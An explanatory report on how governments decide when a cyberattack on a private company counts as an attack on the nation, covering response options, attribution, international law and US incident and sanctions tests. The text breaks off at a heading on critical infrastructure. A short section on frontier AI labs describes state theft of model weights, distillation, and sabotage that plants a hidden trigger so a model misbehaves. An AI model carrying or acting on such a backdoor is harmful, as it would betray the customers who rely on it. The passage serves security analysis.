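# When states treat cyberattacks on private companies as attacks on the nation

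## What does it mean to treat an attack on a company as an attack on the nation?

When hackers working for a foreign government break into a company, usually the police open a case and the company pays for repairs. Occasionally, a president publicly names the foreign state responsible and promises to respond.

The United States treats cyberattacks on companies as police matters almost automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyberwarfare and Cyberterrorism* classes network break-ins and the theft of intellectual property as cybercrime, which law enforcement typically handles. Harding (2025), in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that American policymakers have drifted into handling cyberattacks at home as crimes or natural disasters. The victim recovers and rebuilds, officials call for more resilience,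 and hardly anyone in authority describes the attack as hostile. The government expects companies to protect their own networks, just as they hire their own guards for their buildings.

Public accusations are rare compared with the hacking itself. EuRepoC, a research project that records cyber operations, counted 224 operations in the third quarter of 2025 (*Cyber Conflict Briefing*). *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 official public attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States, 109 of them American. Those 164 attributions are fewer than the operations EuRepoC counted in one quarter, although the two counts measure different things and many of EuRepoC's operations hit targets other than companies.

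### Three senses of the phrase

"Attack on the nation" can describe what leaders say, what the law recognises, or what the government does. These often diverge.

The easiest way for a state to treat an attack on a company as an attack on the nation is to declare that it will. In its 2026 cyber strategy, the US administration warned adversaries that it would no longer regard cyberattacks as a normal part of doing business. The strategy is four pages long, and CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* points out that it contains nothing on matching resources to its goals.

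A politician's description of an intrusion does not change its legal category, even if a senator calls the theft of a company's files an act of war. According to Harding, American policy is not to use force in response to a cyber operation that was not itself an act of force. That leaves diplomatic protests, embargoes and other acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful.

Treating an attack on a company as an attack on the nation also involves conduct, meaning which officials take the case, which tools they use and how much they are willing to sacrifice. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, attacked American water plants. Their stated target was an Israeli company that makes software for control systems. Harding (2026), in *Defense through Offense*, testimony to a House subcommittee, described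 this as a terrorist group trying to impair the water supply of American civilians. The Treasury responded by sanctioning the Guard Corps, which was already under heavy sanctions, and Harding judges that the new sanctions had no practical impact. Harding's description fits an attack on the country, but the government's response was little more than a formality.

A government can also act more firmly than its words suggest. An indictment of a foreign officer looks like ordinary criminal law, but prosecutors write it partly for the officer's government to read.

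Some of the vagueness may be deliberate, since a government that announces a threshold must then act when it is crossed. Some also comes from confusion. CSIS ran war games to see how American policymakers would handle severe cyberattacks, and Harding reports that the players did not know whether to think of an attack as an act of war or as another natural disaster. They also could not settle how much evidence was enough. One comment from the games was that the country should respond proportionally, but first had to work out what a proportional response was.

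Conduct is the most informative of the three senses because a government must give something up to act, and outsiders can see much of what it does. A threshold is the test an intrusion must meet before a government responds in a certain way. Some governments have written down their thresholds, while others leave observers to infer them from how they responded last time.

### What a state can do to a company

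Four kinds of operation matter, and governments react to them very differently.

- Cyber espionage is copying information from a computer system without permission and without damaging the system. In the hack that investigators named Salt Typhoon, intruders linked to China got into American telecommunications firms.
- Commercial espionage is state theft of business secrets in order to give the state's own companies an advantage. The United States accused five Chinese military officers of spying of this sort on American corporations in 2014.
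- Sabotage is an operation meant to damage, disable or corrupt a system or what it produces. The Shamoon attack erased data on thirty thousand computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.
- Coercion is using damage, leaks or threats to make a company do something or stop doing it. The hackers who struck Sony Pictures in 2014 wanted to keep a comedy about North Korea's leader out of cinemas.

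The United States applies the distinction between commercial spying and other spying to itself as well as to others. American agencies may break into foreign networks for intelligence, but their own rules prohibit spying for economic gain, as Harding notes. Washington can therefore object to the theft of a turbine design without condemning its own agencies' routine spying.

Spying and sabotage are harder to tell apart while an intrusion is under way, because an intruder who can read files can often delete them. In 2023 American officials and security researchers warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into water, power and port systems in Guam and the mainland United States. The group's access could let Beijing disrupt daily life around the bases from which American troops would leave for a war in the Pacific. Harding wants the United States to announce that it will assume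 destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the sectors whose failure, a government has formally declared, would harm security, the economy or public health. Officials would no longer have to guess the intruder's intent, but Washington would be committed to a severe response even when the intruder was only spying.

### The ladder of responses

*Developing a Proportionate Response to a Cyber Incident* (Feakin, 2015), a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, matches a government's options for responding to the harm done, from a media statement after a website is defaced to military action after a loss of life. The political and legal risks grow with each step. Most of the examples are American because the United States has experimented most in public with these tools, according to Clingendael (2018), a Dutch research institute.

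- A private warning, passed through an embassy or between intelligence services, costs the sender little except surprise: the other side learns that someone has found its hackers, and can change their tools. The target may lose its access but keeps its face.
- Public attribution means naming the responsible state. The sender stakes its credibility, may reveal how it knows, and raises the expectation that something will follow. The target pays mostly in embarrassment, and in the work of replacing servers and code that every defender can now recognise.
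- An indictment is a formal criminal charge. Prosecutors have to commit themselves to evidence that could stand up in court, which usually means publishing more than an intelligence service would like. The accused officers are unlikely ever to stand trial. They do lose the freedom to visit any country that might hand them over, while their government loses very little.
- A sanctions designation places a person or entity on a list that freezes its assets and bars dealings with it. The sender's own firms give up business, and the target may reply in kind, as Russia did when the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea. How much it hurts depends on what the target keeps within reach. The US Treasury designated an alleged hacker and companies in China after Salt Typhoon, The Cipher Brief reports, and the European Union has put Russian military intelligence officers on a list of nine individuals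 and four entities, according to EEAS, its diplomatic service. A company that trades abroad will feel this more than an officer with no foreign bank account.
- Expelling diplomats deprives the target of people, often intelligence officers working under embassy cover. The sender can expect to lose a similar number of its own.
- A covert or military cyber operation uses up access and software flaws that may have taken years to collect, and it ends whatever intelligence that access was yielding. Harding recalls that the Obama administration held back from a cyber reply to Russia's interference in the 2016 election partly for fear of exposing its best weapons. The target loses whatever the operation breaks. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, went after the tools of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm.
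- Force costs both sides the most, in lives and in the risk of a wider war. Feakin would consider it only when an incident causes physical damage, and would start with military posturing. A state acting alone may lawfully use force only in self-defence.

Harding lists four American cyber operations, against a troll farm, the Islamic State, North Korea's missile programme and the Iranian computers behind attacks on tankers. None was a response to the hacking of a private company. The publicly known responses to attacks on companies are mostly milder, although covert responses would be missing from the public record.

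Feakin argues that a state's response should depend on how confident its intelligence agencies are about who did it, how much harm the incident caused, and what means of responding the state has. Low confidence narrows the options even when the harm is severe. He also argues that expelling diplomats over a spying scandal seems proportionate only because states have done it for decades, and in 2015 there was no such customary response to cyberattacks. In the CSIS war games that Harding described in 2025, policymakers were still arguing about what the standard response should be.

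### How a government works out who did it

Attribution is the finding, public or private, that a particular state or group carried out an intrusion. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2025) separates technical, political and legal attribution. Roughly, an analyst can tie an intrusion to a set of servers, a minister can decide to blame a foreign government for it, and a lawyer can assess whether that state is legally responsible for what the hackers did. A government may complete one kind of attribution without going on to the others.

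Investigators start with the break-in itself, examining the intruders' techniques, any malicious software they used and what it did, as Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* explains. Next they trace infrastructure such as the servers from which the hackers sent commands. They combine this with government and industry analysis of why someone would attack this particular victim. Private security firms such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike are very important because they clean up after break-ins at many companies and notice when the same code or server turns up twice. They can also publish their findings without an intelligence agency's permission. Intelligence services add sources that no company has. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, lists human and signals intelligence (informants and intercepted communications) alongside forensics, history and geopolitics.

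Technical traces alone can point to the wrong attacker. In April 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took the French television station TV5 Monde off the air and posted messages supporting the Islamic State on its social media accounts. Two months later French media reported that Russian state hackers were the more likely culprits. According to The Cipher Brief, the purpose of such a disguise may be to weaken the public's confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. The disguise need not fool intelligence services, which can look beyond the forensics.

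A government may know more than it can publish. Suppose an agency identified the hackers by watching them from inside their own network. Publishing that proof would convince almost everybody, but it would also alert the hackers, who could then shut the agency out. If the agency keeps its methods secret, it has to ask the public for trust. SC Magazine reported that Rob Joyce, then the National Security Agency's head of cybersecurity, said confidence is "100 percent" when the White House blames a state from the podium, as it did over Sony Pictures. Joyce was speaking for one of the agencies that make these findings, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

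Disclosing more detail lets other governments, researchers and journalists test the accusation, and EU Cyber Direct argues that their agreement can increase the political and reputational damage to the accused. Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat public attribution as a trade-off among many such considerations. ORF America (2023) found that in many cases states decide to say nothing. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence about its threshold, because it may have thought the attack trivial or had a source to protect.

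### The agencies behind the hackers

Five organisations recur in Western accusations. The officers whom the United States charged in 2014 belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, often works through contractors. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has carried out destructive operations as well as spying. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, tends to steal information quietly. North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau runs its clandestine operations abroad, including hacking.

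### Frontier AI labs and model weights

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence models. Its most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.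 The lab's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy, so a state could use it for purposes the lab forbids, such as attacking other networks.

Besides a model's weights, the techniques and know-how that make training more efficient are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines these methods. Because of such advances, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model therefore becomes outdated quickly, but the methods behind it would still help the thief build the next one. The study warns that stealing them could save an adversary years. Methods are also harder to guard than weights because people share them in documents and conversations and carry them in memory.

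A company can copy some of an AI model's abilities without breaking in or taking its weights. In distillation, it asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of doing this, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A state might prefer to sabotage an AI model. It could ruin a training run and set a rival back by months, or it could alter the weights so that, once customers rely on the model, it fails or misbehaves on a hidden cue. The damage could spread well beyond the lab.

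The labs already plan for hostile governments. According to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for risks inside the company. OpenAI told the newspaper that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". In December 2026, the newspaper cited security reviews that put both companies at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, as recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A lab at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

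## When does international law count harm to a company as a wrong against its state?

An attack on a private company can wrong its state because international law protects a state's territory and its freedom to govern, and the company's computers are on that territory whoever owns them. In the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), the EU's member governments agreed that a state has jurisdiction over the computer infrastructure on its territory and over people engaged in cyber activities there. They made no exception for private machines. Iran's armed forces were more explicit in 2020, when they said that the ban on force protects vital infrastructure "whether owned by the public or private sector" (quoted in Schmitt and Pakkam's 2024 survey of national positions on force, *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*).

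The same act can wrong both a state and private parties. When the United States mined Nicaragua's harbours in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice found that the mines impaired both Nicaragua's sovereignty over its waters and the right of foreign ships to reach its ports.

Lawyers ask what an operation did and whether a state was behind it. They classify operations, from least to most serious, as violations of sovereignty, prohibited interventions, uses of force or armed attacks. Only an armed attack gives the victim state the right to use force in self-defense.

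### Where the rules come from

Most of these rules are older than the internet. They come from the UN Charter and from custom, meaning what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice set out much of the custom in *Nicaragua v. United States*, its 1986 judgment on the American campaign against Nicaragua's government. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and had armed and trained a rebel force, the contras. The court rejected the American argument that this was helping to defend El Salvador.

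In 2007 hackers operating mostly from Russian territory flooded Estonia's networks, and government lawyers could not readily say whether Estonia had suffered an armed attack. Two years later NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, brought together international lawyers to work out how existing law applied. Jensen (2018), one of those experts, describes the process in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. A rule entered the manual only if all the experts accepted it, and the commentary recorded where they disagreed. More than fifty states reviewed the draft of the second edition, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, but it has no legal force, and its introduction presents it as the opinion of the experts alone.

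Governments' own statements count for more, because only states can make international law or settle what it means. EU Cyber Direct's *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* found that 13 of the EU's 27 members had issued national positions by April 2024. The 55 members of the African Union had adopted a common position that January, and the EU issued a joint declaration in November.

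### Sovereignty

Governments disagree about whether a foreign intelligence service violates the sovereignty of a chemicals company's home state when it breaks into the company over the internet and copies its formulas but leaves every machine working.

France takes one of the broadest views. Its defence ministry's 2019 paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, treats any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. According to the Opinio Juris legal commentary *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), this covers any operation that breaches a system's confidentiality, so the violation occurs as soon as the intruder gets in. A state that copied a French company's formulas would therefore wrong France, although the French government would weigh the gravity of the breach before deciding how to respond.

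The Tallinn experts agreed that a state must not violate another's sovereignty by cyber means. To count as a violation, an operation had to infringe the other state's territorial integrity or interfere with the functions of its government. A state violates sovereignty if its agent enters the country and infects a computer with a USB stick. For operations from abroad, most of the experts did not count malicious code in a foreign system as a violation if the system kept working. By this test, copying the formulas would not violate sovereignty, but wiping the company's computers probably would.

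The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyberattack can break. In *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021), the UK government argued that any prohibition must have a clear basis in custom or a treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty supplies none beyond the ban on intervention. It repeated this position a year later, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*. On this view, even wiping a company's computers is lawful between states unless it amounts to intervention or force. Britain therefore has fewer legal grounds for accusing other states when its companies are attacked, but it presumably has more freedom to conduct its own operations abroad.

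Some American military lawyers have leaned toward the same view. Colonel Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, argued in 2017 that sovereignty underlies binding rules, such as the ban on force, but is not itself a binding rule. Jensen thinks states adapt sovereignty to each domain. They let satellites pass over their territory but not aircraft, and in cyberspace they have so far tolerated operations on one another's territory that do not interfere with government functions. Under that approach, a chemicals company would get little protection. Neither view is an official American position. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, complained of a "relative vacuum" of public state practice.

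The EU's governments rejected the British position in 2024, declaring that a violation of sovereignty is a wrongful act even when it involves no intervention and no force. Norway, which is outside the EU, takes the same position in CCDCOE's collection. But the EU text uses the two Tallinn tests, territorial integrity and government functions, and leaves open whether copying files infringes either. The African Union's common position goes as far as France's, treating any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful, however little harm follows.

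### Espionage and stolen trade secrets

The dispute over sovereignty is partly about spying. States routinely make espionage a crime at home, and some have passed laws authorising their own services to spy abroad, but they have not treated spying in itself as a breach of international law. A strict rule against entering foreign networks would outlaw spying that many of them do every day.

Under the Tallinn experts' Rule 32, which reflects this practice, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method may. Jensen reports that most of the experts thought copying data from abroad broke no rule, while a few thought a theft could be severe enough to be unlawful. They also discussed an agent who enters the country and copies files from a government computer with a USB drive. A majority thought this violated sovereignty, but none of them objected to the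 copying itself.

The experts defined espionage as gathering information secretly or under false pretences, whatever the information is and whoever benefits, so stealing a paint formula is treated the same as stealing a missile plan. Rule 32 does not distinguish, as the United States does, between spying for security and spying for profit. A government that wants to call commercial espionage an international wrong therefore needs another basis, such as the French view of sovereignty or a promise the other state has made.

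A state can also prosecute the thief. International law allows a state to apply its criminal law to cyber activities that have a substantial effect on its territory, even if the hacker acts from abroad. A government can therefore indict a foreign officer for stealing trade secrets even when it could not accuse the officer's state of breaking international law. Some foreign officials have immunity, though, and a state may not make arrests on another state's territory without that state's consent or specific legal authority.

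### Intervention

The ban on intervention is less controversial, and Britain accepts it too. The court held in *Nicaragua* that the interference must bear on something a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the court called the "very essence" of the wrong. Chatham House (2019), a British research institute, describes coercion as depriving the target state of its free will over its sovereign functions to compel an outcome.

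An attack on a company meets this test only if it puts pressure on the government. Canada's example, cited in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, is a cyber operation that disrupts a major gas pipeline and so compels the state to change its position in talks on an energy accord. The pipeline can belong to the state or to shareholders, since the government is what the operation compels to change position.

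Britain gives looser examples of what could be unlawful, depending on the circumstances. They are manipulating an election, undermining the stability of a financial system and targeting essential medical services. Private banks and hospitals may be the immediate victims of the last two. Britain does not say what the attacker must be trying to make the targeted state do. Perhaps it thinks that taking away a state's control over such services is enough to count as coercion.

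Coercing a company is not the same as coercing its state. When hackers tried to keep Sony Pictures from releasing a film, the decision belonged to the studio. Theft is even further from coercion, because the spy who copies the chemicals company's formulas isn't trying to make anyone change course. Only the French position might cover some thefts, because it extends to interference that "causes or may cause harm" to France's political, economic, social or cultural system and does not mention coercion.

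### Force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. States agree that the ban covers cyber operations and that whether an operation violates it depends on the effects, whatever the weapon. Most states judge those effects using a comparison that the International Court of Justice made in *Nicaragua*.

The court held that a state commits an armed attack when it sends armed bands across a border to carry out a raid that would count as an armed attack if regular troops had done it. The test was whether the raid's "scale and effects" made it more than a mere frontier incident. The court also held that giving rebels weapons or supplies was not an armed attack but could be a use of force.

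The Tallinn experts applied the court's test for armed bands to hackers. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force. Scale means how much harm there is, and effects means what kind. Rule 71 also uses scale and effects to decide whether an operation is an armed attack. The court had devised the comparison for self-defence, but Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objected to using it for force.

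Destruction at a private company can meet this test. If hackers override the safety controls at the chemicals company and a tank explodes, they have caused damage that a bomb could have caused. Poland gives the example of permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel gives the example of hacking a railway network to make trains collide. Neither example depends on who owns the plant or the railway.

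For less obvious cases, the Tallinn experts listed factors that governments were likely to weigh when deciding whether a state's cyberattack was a use of force. These include how severe the harm was, how quickly and directly it followed, how deeply the intruders penetrated, whether the military took part and what the target was. Only severity can be decisive by itself. States pick different factors from the list and add their own, so two governments could disagree about whether the same attack on a company qualifies.

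### Harm without physical damage

States disagree most sharply about operations that cause no physical damage, such as erasing a bank's records or stopping its payments. Their positions range from being cautiously open to counting such an operation as a wrong against the state to focusing on physical harm.

| Government | Can an operation without physical damage be a use of force? | Source |
|---|---|---|
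| France (2019) | Yes, depending on such things as the attacker, the extent of the intrusion, the effects and the target | CCDCOE |
| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot be ruled out if the financial or economic impact is very serious | Schmitt and Pakkam |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, if sabotage of the banking system or similar operations cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation | Schmitt and Pakkam |
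| United Kingdom (2021) | Only if its effects are the same as or similar to those of physical means | UK government |
| United States (2021) | Stresses death, injury and significant destruction, but also weighs context, target and intent | Schmitt and Pakkam |
| Denmark (2023) | Cannot be ruled out, for example if the financial system fails and the economic damage is significant | Schmitt and Pakkam |
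| European Union (2024) | Possibly, if the combined effects are comparable to those of physical force | Council of the European Union |

Italy also leaves room for operations that interrupt essential services without physical damage, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*.

The case for including harm without physical damage starts with people's dependence on computers. The EU's governments argue that an operation can severely interrupt daily life without damaging any object. A country whose banks cannot make payments for a month may suffer more than one that loses a warehouse to a missile. The *Nicaragua* judgment slightly supports this argument. The court treated arming and training the contras as a use of force although those acts themselves injured nobody, and the Tallinn experts concluded that force need not cause physical damage directly.

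The long-standing opposing view is that economic pressure is not force. Before cyber operations existed, states had largely settled that sanctions do not violate Article 2(4), however much harm they cause. An operation that shuts down a stock exchange arguably resembles an embargo more than an air raid. Counting more acts as force is also dangerous, because it will give governments more occasions to respond with force.

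Even the broader positions would rarely cover an attack on a single company. The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian examples concern a national economy or a banking system. Erasing the chemicals company's research might bankrupt it without counting as a use of force under any published position, unless the loss spread far beyond the company. A firm that clears payments for every bank in the country would be a stronger case because its failure would halt business across the country.

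### Armed attack

In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Most governments that have addressed the point follow the court, but the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence, a position Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier. The difference might matter after an explosion at one chemical plant. The United States could claim a right to respond with force, while most other governments would first have to argue that the explosion was grave enough to be an armed attack.

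Official tests for an armed attack focus mainly on physical harm. The British government lists destruction of property, injury and death among the factors, and the EU's governments add damage to computer infrastructure and indirect casualties. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. France would also count considerable economic damage, for instance if the failure of critical infrastructure paralysed whole areas of national activity. The Dutch government is open to this idea but has cautioned that there is no international consensus on treating an attack without casualties or physical damage as an armed attack.

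The legal scholars Gill and Szabó, quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, suggest that a non-physical operation could count as an armed attack if a state or an organised armed group carried it out and it stopped a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, in a way that nobody could easily reverse. Almost no theft from a company would come close to meeting this standard. In 2019 the French defence ministry observed that no state had yet classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

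The company has no say in how the harm is classified. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that the victim state must itself declare that it has suffered an armed attack, and that other states may not use force on its behalf unless it asks them to. The same rule applies to Article 5 of NATO's treaty, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

NATO has left vague the threshold at which cyberattacks amount to an armed attack. In the *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), the allies recognised that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, reach it. They said the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5. France had already taken a similar view of accumulated attacks in 2019.

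Accumulation could matter a great deal to companies, because a campaign that disabled one hospital group, then a port operator, then several power suppliers might count as an armed attack even if no single incident did. It is less clear how accumulation would apply to theft. Stealing a thousand databases causes a larger loss than stealing one, but it still destroys nothing, and the allies gave no sign that they had theft in mind.

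### The link to a state

Under international law, an operation counts as a violation of sovereignty, an intervention or a use of force only if a state is responsible for it. Lawyers disagree about whether the same is true of an armed attack. A state is clearly responsible for its own organs, including its military and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. If the PLA or the GRU breaks into a company, China or Russia is responsible for any legal wrong involved.

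Attacks by contractors and patriotic hackers are much harder to attribute to a state. Their acts count as the state's if they follow its instructions or act under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the operation as its own. Encouragement is not enough. Applying the case law to cyber operations, Jensen shows that a government could supply the hacking tools, choose the target and set the date, and still not be legally responsible. The use of a government's servers is not usually sufficient proof either, since outsiders can hijack or imitate them.

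When hackers are not acting for a state, the victim state can try to hold their host state to a duty of due diligence. The EU's governments regard this duty as binding, so a state that knows of harmful operations from its territory must take feasible steps against them. Britain considers it a voluntary norm. France accepts the duty and would consider countermeasures, but not force, against a state that neglected it. The French paper notes that most of the Tallinn experts would let the victim of a large-scale attack use force in self-defence against the host state if nothing else could counter the attack and the host state was unwilling or unable to stop the hackers.

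A government does not have to publish its evidence. Britain and France both say so, and the EU's governments hold that a state can keep its whole finding confidential without weakening its legal position.

### What the victim state may do

After an armed attack, the victim state may use force in self-defence if nothing less will work, and only as much as the defence requires. It may respond physically even if the attack was purely digital. Poland argues that an attacker with few computers of its own would have little to fear if the response had to be digital too. The state must report its actions to the UN Security Council.

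For lesser wrongs the main remedy is the countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. The wronged state might break into the responsible state's servers to disable hacking tools, or suspend an obligation unrelated to computers. It may not use force, the harm it causes must be proportionate to the injury it suffered, and the measure must end when the wrong ends. The measure should also be reversible as far as possible, though the Tallinn experts thought this did not rule out deleting data. The wronged state should normally give notice, but Britain and France make exceptions because a warning could let the other side block the operation.

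The dispute about sovereignty matters in practice mainly because a state may lawfully take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act. If another state copies a French company's formulas, France can say that it has been wronged and may take countermeasures. Britain, on its own reading of the law, could not make that claim about the same theft from a British company.

Countermeasures are also hard to justify against brief intrusions, because a countermeasure is supposed to end a wrong and a hacker may be in and out of a network within minutes. Britain holds that short operations forming a wider pattern can together count as one wrongful act that justifies a response. This favours governments that have kept track of earlier intrusions.

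The right to take countermeasures also belongs only to the injured state, not to the company, and France wants states to prohibit private firms from hacking back on their own behalf. France also holds that the law does not allow a small country to ask a more capable ally to take countermeasures in its place. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, though they split over whether an ally may help the injured state take its own.

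A state may instead plead necessity to justify an otherwise unlawful act. The act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger to one of the state's essential interests, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The EU's governments would consider whether the targeted infrastructure matters to the state as a whole, so a private power grid could qualify, but a chemicals company's research almost certainly would not.

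A state can always respond with retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful, because such acts need no earlier wrong to justify them. A government can expel diplomats or reduce financial relations over a stolen formula even if it believes, as Britain does, that the theft did not violate international law. It can therefore decide for itself which companies' losses warrant a response of this kind.

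## Which written tests do governments use to decide that a company's loss is a national matter?

Several governments have written domestic tests to help decide which companies' losses call for a response. The tests determine which officials take charge of an incident, whose assets the government may freeze and, in Japan, when the police or armed forces may break into a foreign server.

Applying each test to the same hypothetical theft makes the tests easier to compare. A foreign intelligence service breaks into a manufacturer's network and copies the designs of its newest gas turbine. Nothing stops working, and the company still has its files. It estimates it will lose $200 million in sales to a rival in the intruders' country. The company is American, European or Japanese, depending on whose test is being applied.

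### The American "significant cyber incident"

The main American test for taking an incident out of routine channels is in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, which the White House issued in 2016. It covers attacks on private companies as well as on the government. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or the information on them. An incident becomes significant if it is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to America's national security interests, foreign relations or economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety. Officials may assess related incidents together, so thefts from five turbine makers could qualify even if no single theft would.

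The copying is clearly a cyber incident, because the designs are no longer confidential. It is harder to call it a significant one, because the economic harm has to fall on the United States as a whole, and $200 million is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the country's annual output. An official who wanted to use that label would do better to argue from national security, for instance if the navy's ships run on a version of the same turbine.

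Federal agencies also grade incidents on a severity scale from 0 to 5. A level 2 incident "may" affect national security, the economy, public confidence or the other interests in the directive. A level 3 incident is likely to have a "demonstrable" impact on them, and a level 4 incident a "significant" one. Level 5 is for imminent threats to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant cyber incidents. The scale also ranks attackers' aims, placing the theft of sensitive information below destroying data and damaging equipment. The levels differ in wording, and none specifies a dollar figure or number of victims, so two conscientious officials could disagree about whether the turbine theft belongs at level 2 or level 3.

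PPD-41 does not make any one official responsible for declaring an incident significant. The Cyber Response Group, a committee that supports the National Security Council, coordinates policy on such incidents. That group or the committees above it can order agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a particular incident, and two participating agencies can also have one formed by requesting it. The FBI then leads the investigation, including the work of identifying who was responsible. The Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help to the victim, and the Director of National Intelligence's office leads on intelligence. The company still deals with its own customers, lawyers and regulators.

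The government must form the group in one situation, when a significant incident affects owners or operators on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Even then, the White House directive requires agencies only to coordinate, not to accuse, sanction or retaliate against anyone. In 2018 a State Department report on deterrence was still proposing a "broader menu of consequences" that the United States could impose swiftly after a significant cyber incident.

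### The American sanctions order

Executive Order 13694, issued in April 2015, allows the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, to sanction people responsible for certain cyber operations from abroad (White House, 2015). In a statement, President Obama called it a tool "for countering the most significant cyber threats that we face" (White House, 2015).

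The Treasury has to find that the operation involved a harm on the order's list and that it contributed, or was reasonably likely to lead, to a threat to the country. The list now covers:

- harming computers that support critical infrastructure, or compromising the services that infrastructure companies provide;
- disrupting a computer or network, or compromising the integrity of the information on it;
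- taking money, intellectual property, confidential business information or personal data "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain";
- interfering with elections by tampering with or stealing information;
- carrying out ransomware attacks on Americans, or on allies and partners of the United States.

The 2015 order set a stricter test. It required a "significant" disruption or theft that resulted in a "significant" threat to national security, foreign policy, or the country's economic health or financial stability. In December 2016, after Russia interfered in that year's presidential election, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2017) extended the order to cover harm to elections.

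President Biden made the larger change for companies four days before leaving office, in the White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). This order added ransomware and deleted "significant" from the main clauses, so a theft need only contribute to "a threat". It also replaced "trade secrets" with the broader "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information". The Treasury no longer has to consider whether stolen files meet the legal definition of a trade secret, which usually depends on how carefully the owner guarded them. President Trump kept this wording. In June 2025, the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) changed the sanctions criteria only by replacing "any person" with "any foreign person", so Americans can no longer be sanctioned under them.

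The turbine theft fits the clause on intellectual property if the intruders meant to help a manufacturer in their country. It does not fit if they wanted to use the designs in a warship, because the clause requires a commercial motive. The Treasury could then use a separate clause about unauthorised access to American computers, but that clause still requires a "significant threat". The infrastructure and disruption clauses would not apply, because the company's computers and services kept working.

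The order also applies to the rival that builds the turbine, if it knew the designs were stolen and if the theft contributed to a threat to the United States.

The Treasury judges whether a $200 million loss threatens the economic health of the United States. In February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Treasury used the order against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of exploits, which are techniques for getting into computers through software flaws. A former employee of an American defence contractor had sold Operation Zero at least eight stolen exploits, and the Treasury alleged that it resold them to at least one unauthorised user. The contractor had developed the exploits only for the United States government and its allies, so the link to national security was obvious. That link would be harder to show for a turbine used in civilian power stations.

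### What a place on the critical infrastructure list changes

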